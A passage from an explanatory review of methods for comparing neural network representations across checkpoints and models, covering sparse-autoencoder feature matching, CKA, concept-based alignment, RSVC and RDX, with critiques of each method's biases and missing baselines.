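Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. The bilingual latents helped most in both languages, but the improvement was only about 2%. Because the test adds the final model's directions to a much earlier checkpoint, the improvement means some of those directions must already have been usable at step 10,000. This fits the evidence from Pythia that directions change most before then. The effect depends on the amount added. With twice the strength and only 1,000 latents, English and Japanese latents both made predictions worse on average.

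### No similarity scores on the same checkpoints

Neither Stecher and colleagues nor Inaba and colleagues computed CKA or another similarity score between their checkpoints, and the summary of Inglis's project doesn't mention one. Bayazit and colleagues came closer to combining the two approaches, because before training their crosscoders they chose checkpoints that showed shifts in both representation and behaviour. The results described so far therefore can't show that feature matching found a change in a language model that a similarity score would have missed.

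Theory doesn't determine what the scores would have been. The change in decoder directions would lower CKA only if the features had rotated independently of one another, and the massive activations could push the score close to 1 either way.

Stecher and colleagues did calculate simpler statistics of the whole activation space. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations occupy, fell from 84 at step 80,000 to 28 at step 120,000 and 13 at the end. The drop showed that the layer had reorganised, without needing a dictionary, and explained why the SAE failed. But effective rank describes one checkpoint at a time, so two checkpoints with the same rank could represent entirely different things.

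The missing CKA comparison would take little work. Seven checkpoints form 21 pairs, so four layers require 84 scores per model, all from activations the researchers already had to record. Computing each score with and without the massive activations would show whether the first 1,000 steps stand out as clearly in CKA as they do in the appearance and disappearance of latents.

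## Vision transformers: features over epochs and layers, compared with CKA

Järve and colleagues computed CKA on the same checkpoints whose features they tracked, so their vision transformer allows a comparison of the two methods that is missing for Pythia. They trained two copies of ViT-Tiny, a small network with 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11), for 300 epochs, or passes over the training data. The copy trained on ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand classes, reached 72.55% accuracy. The copy trained on Mixed 10, which sorts ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes, reached 86.37%.

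All the activations come from the CLS token, an extra position that the network processes alongside the image patches and uses to predict the class. Its vector starts the same for every image, and the layers add information from the patches. A feature detectable in an earlier layer has therefore reached the CLS token earlier, but the patches may have contained it before then.

### One map per feature

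The researchers trained a separate SAE with 960 latents for each checkpoint and layer they sampled. They then chose a reference point, such as epoch 100 and layer 4, and compared each latent found there with every other epoch and layer. If $a$ is the latent's activation profile at the reference point, its score elsewhere is

$$S = \max\Big(\rho\big(a,\, a^{\mathrm{fixed}}\big),\; \max_j \rho\big(a,\, b_j\big)\Big),$$

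where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The profile $a^{\mathrm{fixed}}$ comes from applying the reference SAE to the other checkpoint's activations, and $b_j$ is the profile of latent $j$ in the SAE trained on those activations.

A fixed SAE can no longer detect a feature whose direction has changed, and an independent SAE may never have learned the feature. If only one of them fails, the other can still give a high score. Plotting the scores by epoch and layer shows where the feature is detectable.

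Taking a maximum can only raise the score, so a chance match in either part appears directly in the map. Chance matches also score higher in deeper layers and later in training, where the SAEs have more live latents.

### Layer centre, drift and stability

To summarise a map, Järve and colleagues first set negative scores to zero and discard weak ones. The threshold for each feature is half its highest score anywhere other than at the reference point itself. If $K_t$ is the set of layers above the threshold at epoch $t$, the layer centre is

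$$m_t = \sum_{\ell \in K_t} \ell\, P_{\ell,t}, \qquad P_{\ell,t} = \frac{e^{S_{\ell,t}}}{\sum_{j \in K_t} e^{S_{j,t}}} .$$

Here is a made-up feature whose highest score is 0.80, so its threshold is 0.40:

| Epoch | Layers above the threshold, with scores | Layer centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 (0.45), 7 (0.60), 8 (0.50) | 7.0 |
| 50 | 5 (0.70), 6 (0.70) | 5.5 |
| 300 | 4 (0.70), 5 (0.80) | 4.5 |

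A feature's drift is its average layer over the last 5% of the epochs in which it is active, minus its average layer over the first 5%. If epochs 10 and 300 are typical of those periods, the drift here is $-2.5$, and the minus sign means the feature moved towards earlier layers.

Stability is the share of a feature's active time that it spends within one layer of its most common layer. Suppose the feature in the table spends 10% of its active time in the state shown for epoch 10, 20% in the state for epoch 50 and 70% in the state for epoch 300. Its most common layer is then 5, and its stability is about 0.93. Järve and colleagues call a feature stable only if its stability is at least 0.7 and its drift is less than half a layer. This feature's drift exceeds one layer, so it counts as migratory instead.

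A third category, spread features, takes precedence over both. A feature is spread if its average localisation score is below 0.5. This score runs from 1, for a feature found in a single layer, to 0, for one found equally in all 12. If a feature is equally strong in each layer where it passes the threshold, its localisation score is 0.56 for three layers and 0.44 for four, so a feature that usually passes in four or more layers is spread. The percentages of migrating features exclude spread features, however far their centres move.

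The layer centre depends more on which layers pass the threshold than on how well they match. A layer with a score of 0.80 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.41. If layer 9 had a score of 0.41 instead of 0.39 at epoch 300, the centre would jump from 4.5 to 5.7. Averaging over hundreds of latents smooths out such jumps, but the drift measured for any single feature is sensitive to small changes in score.

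### Which way features move

At most 4% of the features from any reference point moved towards deeper layers, mostly at early checkpoints. Movement towards earlier layers was more common and happened mainly in the first part of training. Features from early layers were affected most on ImageNet-1k, and those from later layers on Mixed 10.

The typical path depends on the reference epoch. Features found at epoch 1 started with centres around layers 3 to 5 and moved to around layers 1 to 3. Most of those found at epochs 100, 200 or 300 were in layer 4 or deeper early in training and shifted by one to three layers by the end.

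Deeper layers stabilised first. Early layers stabilised later, and a smaller share of their features ever became stable. Features from early layers nevertheless had long active lifetimes, while features that the middle and deep layers learned early in training tended to be short-lived. The researchers suggest that residual connections may contribute to this, since they can carry a feature from an early layer through all the later ones.

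They also sorted latents by the images that activated them. A latent counted as class-specific if its activation for the second-ranked class was less than half that for the top class. Among the latents they examined, 8% were class-specific at epoch 1, 27% at epoch 100 and 33% at epoch 300. They found no noticeable difference in how class-specific and other latents migrated.

Some results may reflect the size of the dictionary. In the deeper layers, latents responded to many classes on ImageNet-1k but to few on Mixed 10. Järve and colleagues suggest that 960 latents are too few for each of the thousand ImageNet classes to have its own. The migration patterns were broadly similar on both datasets, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, since the datasets also differ in how fine-grained their classes are and how many test images they have.

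### What else could produce the pattern

The SAEs reconstruct deep layers worse than early ones, and their reconstructions get worse as training goes on. If they also miss more features where reconstruction is worse, a feature that exists in layers 4 to 8 could appear to move towards layer 4. The growing number of live latents in deep layers has the opposite effect, because it makes high matches there more likely. A seed baseline at each point would help distinguish these effects from real movement.

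The relative threshold can also distort the timing. A feature's highest score will often come from a neighbouring epoch, but the network changes quickly early in training, so even neighbouring epochs may match less well then. That would lower the threshold and let weaker matches pass, which could explain part of the early movement.

In the extreme case, a latent that matches nothing would seem to be present in all 12 layers throughout training. On Mixed 10's 2,700 test images, the best of 960 unrelated latents would have a correlation of roughly 0.07 with it at every epoch and layer. Nearly all of these scores would exceed half the highest one, so the latent would count as spread and have a very long lifetime. Järve and colleagues found spread features mainly at the start of training and in early layers, and long lifetimes without stability in some of the same places. Genuine copying through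 the residual stream would look much the same, but a shuffled baseline would help to distinguish it from chance matches.

The summary measures give little evidence about whether a trajectory follows one feature, so the researchers also looked at individual cases. One latent from epoch 1, layer 8 responded to tube-like objects, and so did its best matches at the later checkpoints they inspected. This is reassuring but covers only one latent. The researchers trained one network per dataset and say stronger claims would need several random seeds.

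### One CKA map beside many feature maps

Järve and colleagues computed linear CKA between layer 8 of the ImageNet network at epoch 1 and every sampled epoch and layer, covering 12 layers and 120 epochs. They show the resulting map next to maps of several individual features from the same starting point. The CKA map captures the general trend, but the feature maps differ from it and from each other, with features persisting in different layers and for different lengths of time.

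CKA's small-sample bias is negligible with this many images, so the maps differ because the CKA map gives one value for each epoch and layer, while the feature maps give one for each latent. The CKA map therefore cannot show which features from epoch 1 were still in layer 8 at epoch 100.

The comparison is only visual, however, and the researchers chose the features to be diverse. They don't report how many of the other latents follow the CKA trend, or identify a point where CKA is close to 1 even though most features have changed. Some of the variety may be noise from matching, since an average over many noisy maps would look smoother than any one of them even if all the features followed the same path.

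The scales also differ, because CKA weights directions by variance, whereas each feature map gives a rank correlation for one latent regardless of its variance. A more informative test would average the maps of all the latents at the reference point, once with equal weights and once weighted by variance, and compare both averages with the CKA map. Repeating this test with a second SAE at the reference point would show how much of the variety is reproducible.

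Järve and colleagues also use CKA to justify studying such a small network. They cite a 2023 finding by Shaoru Wang and colleagues, that ViT-Tiny and the larger ViT-Base look similar under CKA, as grounds for generalising to other vision transformers. But they also argue that high CKA doesn't imply shared features, so a high score can't establish that features in the larger network migrate in the same way.

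### Breaking a score down by clusters

Another approach keeps a score for the whole layer but builds it from parts that people can inspect. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, define a concept as a cluster of activation vectors. The cluster can have any shape, whereas an SAE latent corresponds to a single direction.

They reduce the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then look for dense regions. Each input gets a membership between 0 and 1 in each cluster. Two networks are similar if they group the inputs in similar ways:

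$$\mathrm{CBA} = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\, d_P(i,j) - d_Q(i,j) \,\big| ,$$

where $d_P(i,j)$ is the distance between the memberships of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first network, $d_Q(i,j)$ is the same for the second, and CBA stands for concept-based alignment.

If every membership is 0 or 1, this is the Rand index, the share of pairs that are either together in both networks' clusters or apart in both. For example, given two cats and two cars, suppose one network groups the cats together and the cars together, while the other puts both cats and the first car in one cluster and the second car in another. Both networks put the cats together and separate each cat from the second car, so they agree on three of the six pairs and the index is 0.5.

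The Rand index is also biased. When there are many clusters, most pairs are split between different clusters in both networks, and the index counts this as agreement. Two random groupings into 10 equal clusters agree on 82% of pairs, and with 100 clusters they agree on 98%. Soft memberships change these figures, but the formula does not correct for chance, and the number of clusters in the networks rises with depth.

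Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to four vision transformers with the same architecture. One was trained on ImageNet labels, one was CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and the other two, DINO and MAE, learned from images alone. As a check, they assumed that a layer should be most similar to one of its neighbours and counted how often this was true. They repeated the count with other definitions of a concept:

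| Definition of a concept | Share of layers that pass, image patches | Share that pass, CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster of any shape | 0.90–1.00 | 0.75–1.00 |
| Spherical cluster (k-means) | 0.81–1.00 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Principal component | 0.45–1.00 | 0.33–0.75 |
| Linear subspace of several dimensions | 0.70–0.90 | 0.16–0.33 |

The ranges cover the four networks. Dense clusters did best overall, although principal components beat them on DINO's patches. This check only compares different ways of defining concepts, so it doesn't show whether CKA would have passed as often. It also tests only the total score, not whether the method matches individual concepts correctly.

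For individual concepts, they apply the same kind of formula to the memberships in one cluster from each network. With memberships of 0 or 1, the distance comes to $2e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of inputs that belong to exactly one of the two clusters. This favours rare concepts:

| Two concepts | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each covers 1% of inputs, with no members in common | 0.04 | −0.01 |
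| Each covers 30% of inputs, with 90% of members in common | 0.11 | 0.86 |

The unrelated pair has the smaller distance. A short distance is therefore meaningful only among concepts of similar size, and correlation is safer for matching rare ones.

The method matched individual concepts between networks, which a single similarity score cannot do. When the researchers paired concepts from layer 6 of DINO and MAE one-to-one, close pairs included blurriness and zebra stripes, and distant pairs included fountains and fog-like textures. In every pair of networks, the first half of the layers was more similar than the second half. Within CLIP, DINO and MAE, the layers formed two broad blocks. The network trained on labels instead changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10, where its clusters began to correspond to the ImageNet classes.

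The researchers also conclude that more supervision leaves the late layers less organised by meaning. They base this mostly on how the plots for four networks look. CLIP also had different training data, and UMAP distorted the late layers of the network trained on labels the most. For most networks, two runs of the method on the same network had a similarity of only about 0.84 in late layers, so differences of that size between networks may come from the clustering.

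### Predicting one network's concepts from another

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a method that extracts concepts from one network and tests whether they can be predicted from the other network's neurons. This avoids the problem of two dictionaries dividing the space differently.

For each class, RSVC cuts images into patches and records the activations in a matrix $A_1$. It then factorises the matrix as $A_1 \approx UW$, with ten concepts. Each row of $W$ is a concept's direction, and each column $u$ of $U$ gives its strength in every patch. A linear regression with a sparsity penalty then predicts $u$ from the other network's activations $A_2$:

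$$\text{similarity} = \mathrm{corr}(A_2 w,\, u),$$

measured on images that the regression was not fitted to. A concept that the second network spreads over several neurons, or that a second dictionary would have split, can still get a high score.

The researchers tested this by creating a difference between two image classifiers. Both learned to identify birds, and the researchers added a pink square to some of the pictures. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one duck, the common eider, and on no other species. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures, so it was useless as a cue. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on the test images. The first network had a concept for the pink square, and the second network's similarity to that concept was about 0. The second network was very similar to the first on two other concepts for the eider, its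 black and white plumage and a background of water.

This shows that RSVC can find a missing feature and confirm that others are shared. The researchers report no CKA score for the two networks, so the test doesn't show that CKA would have missed the difference.

On real networks, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared regression with the simpler method of matching each concept to its most correlated counterpart. Regression gave higher similarity for most concepts, partly because one network might have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout while the other has two. They therefore describe the best match as a noisy lower bound on similarity.

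To test whether poorly predicted concepts matter, they replaced one concept's strengths with the regression's predictions, rebuilt the activations and ran the classifier. Worse predictions changed the outputs more for concepts that the network relied on, but made no difference for unimportant ones. Most concepts had similarities above 0.6, but a few were both important and poorly predicted. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer could not reproduce. The regression responded to weight plates and gym equipment instead.

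Two copies of DINO fine-tuned on bird pictures with different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.89. For DINO and MAE fine-tuned on the same pictures, it was 0.80 with either seed. The difference in pretraining therefore had a larger effect than the fine-tuning seed. A similarity of 0.89 between two fine-tuned models would not be evidence of a meaningful change, since a different seed alone can produce it.

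The closest they came to a check against scalar scores was a map of similarity between all pairs of layers, made with the less computationally intensive best-match method. Roughly the first half of ResNet-50 matched the first four layers of the small vision transformer. Raghu and colleagues had reported a similar correspondence in 2021 using CKA. For ResNets, similarity was higher after residual additions than inside the blocks, as in the CKA heatmap of Kornblith and colleagues. The agreement suggests that both kinds of method capture the broad arrangement of layers, but nobody computed how closely the maps agree.

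RSVC's counts still depend on its settings. Extracting 20 concepts per class instead of 10 disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar concepts. A full comparison of two networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on one graphics card.

### Subtracting one table of distances from another

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) drop the dictionaries they used earlier and introduce RDX, which looks directly for inputs that one network groups together and the other doesn't. Like CKA, RDX starts with a table for each network that compares the inputs with one another, but it then subtracts one table from the other and searches the result for groups.

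For each input, RDX ranks all the others by distance, so that 1 means the nearest neighbour. If $D^A_{ij}$ and $D^B_{ij}$ are the ranks in the two networks, the difference is

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma\, \frac{D^A_{ij} - D^B_{ij}}{\min(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij})}\right).$$

A negative value means the pair is closer in network A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a pair ranked 1 in A and 101 in B gets about $-1.00$, but a pair ranked 500 in A and 600 in B gets $-0.01$. RDX then clusters the inputs so that pairs with strongly negative values tend to fall in the same group, and shows up to nine images from each group. Swapping A and B gives the groups specific to the other network.

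The first test compared two checkpoints of a small network trained to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, one from during epoch 1 (94% accuracy) and one from the end of epoch 5 (98%). RDX found oddly written digits that the early checkpoint confused and the late one separated. It also found difficult 3s and 5s that only the late checkpoint grouped correctly.

Three dictionary and clustering methods failed to show this. Two of them displayed the inputs that activated each concept most, which were nearly the same for both checkpoints. The checkpoints differed in weaker activations, which this kind of display leaves out. The third method, an SAE, produced confusing images that even made the weaker checkpoint look better organised.

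The SAE result is limited evidence against feature matching. The SAE had only three latents for a layer with eight neurons, because the researchers set the number of latents to the number of explanations they wanted. The SAEs that Järve and colleagues used have five latents per neuron. The test also did not match latents by their activation profiles over all the inputs, which could have revealed the weaker activations. The result does show that looking only at each latent's top images is a poor way to compare checkpoints.

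Kondapaneni and colleagues also created known differences between networks. For example, they trained one network to label every 5 as a 3, and removed the "spotted wing" concept from a bird classifier's list of 112 concepts. In the examples they show, RDX's images clearly reflected the change. In three comparisons of digit networks, at most two of the six groups of images from either rival method clearly reflected it.

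They also measured how often two images in a group were closer in the network the group was supposed to describe than in the other network, and RDX scored higher than every other method tested. But RDX searches for almost exactly this property, and the researchers chose $\gamma$ to maximise the score on one comparison from each set of experiments. They recommend against optimising the measure directly and say that it needs to be supported by inspecting the images.

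RDX can use CKA to align two networks before subtracting their tables. It fits a linear map to one network's activations that maximises their CKA with the other's, which removes many differences that are only in arrangement. In a comparison of CLIP with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs, one group of maples in autumn colours no longer appeared as a difference after this alignment. Both networks could represent the group, but it was less prominent in the fine-tuned one. Without the alignment, an auditor might have reported it as a feature lost in fine-tuning.

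The wildlife comparison also shows why measuring accuracy can't replace examining the representation. A simple classifier trained on the activations distinguished crows from ravens 79.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 78.7% after, yet RDX found differences in how the two models grouped the pictures. One group specific to the original CLIP consisted of footprints. For maples, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.6%, but only some of the groups corresponded to differences in classification.

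RDX needs a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, and the researchers used no more than about 5,000 images per comparison. A change that affects one input in ten thousand would probably not appear in a set that small. RDX also returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the networks differ in any important way, so its results need to be compared with results for two networks that differ only in their random seed.
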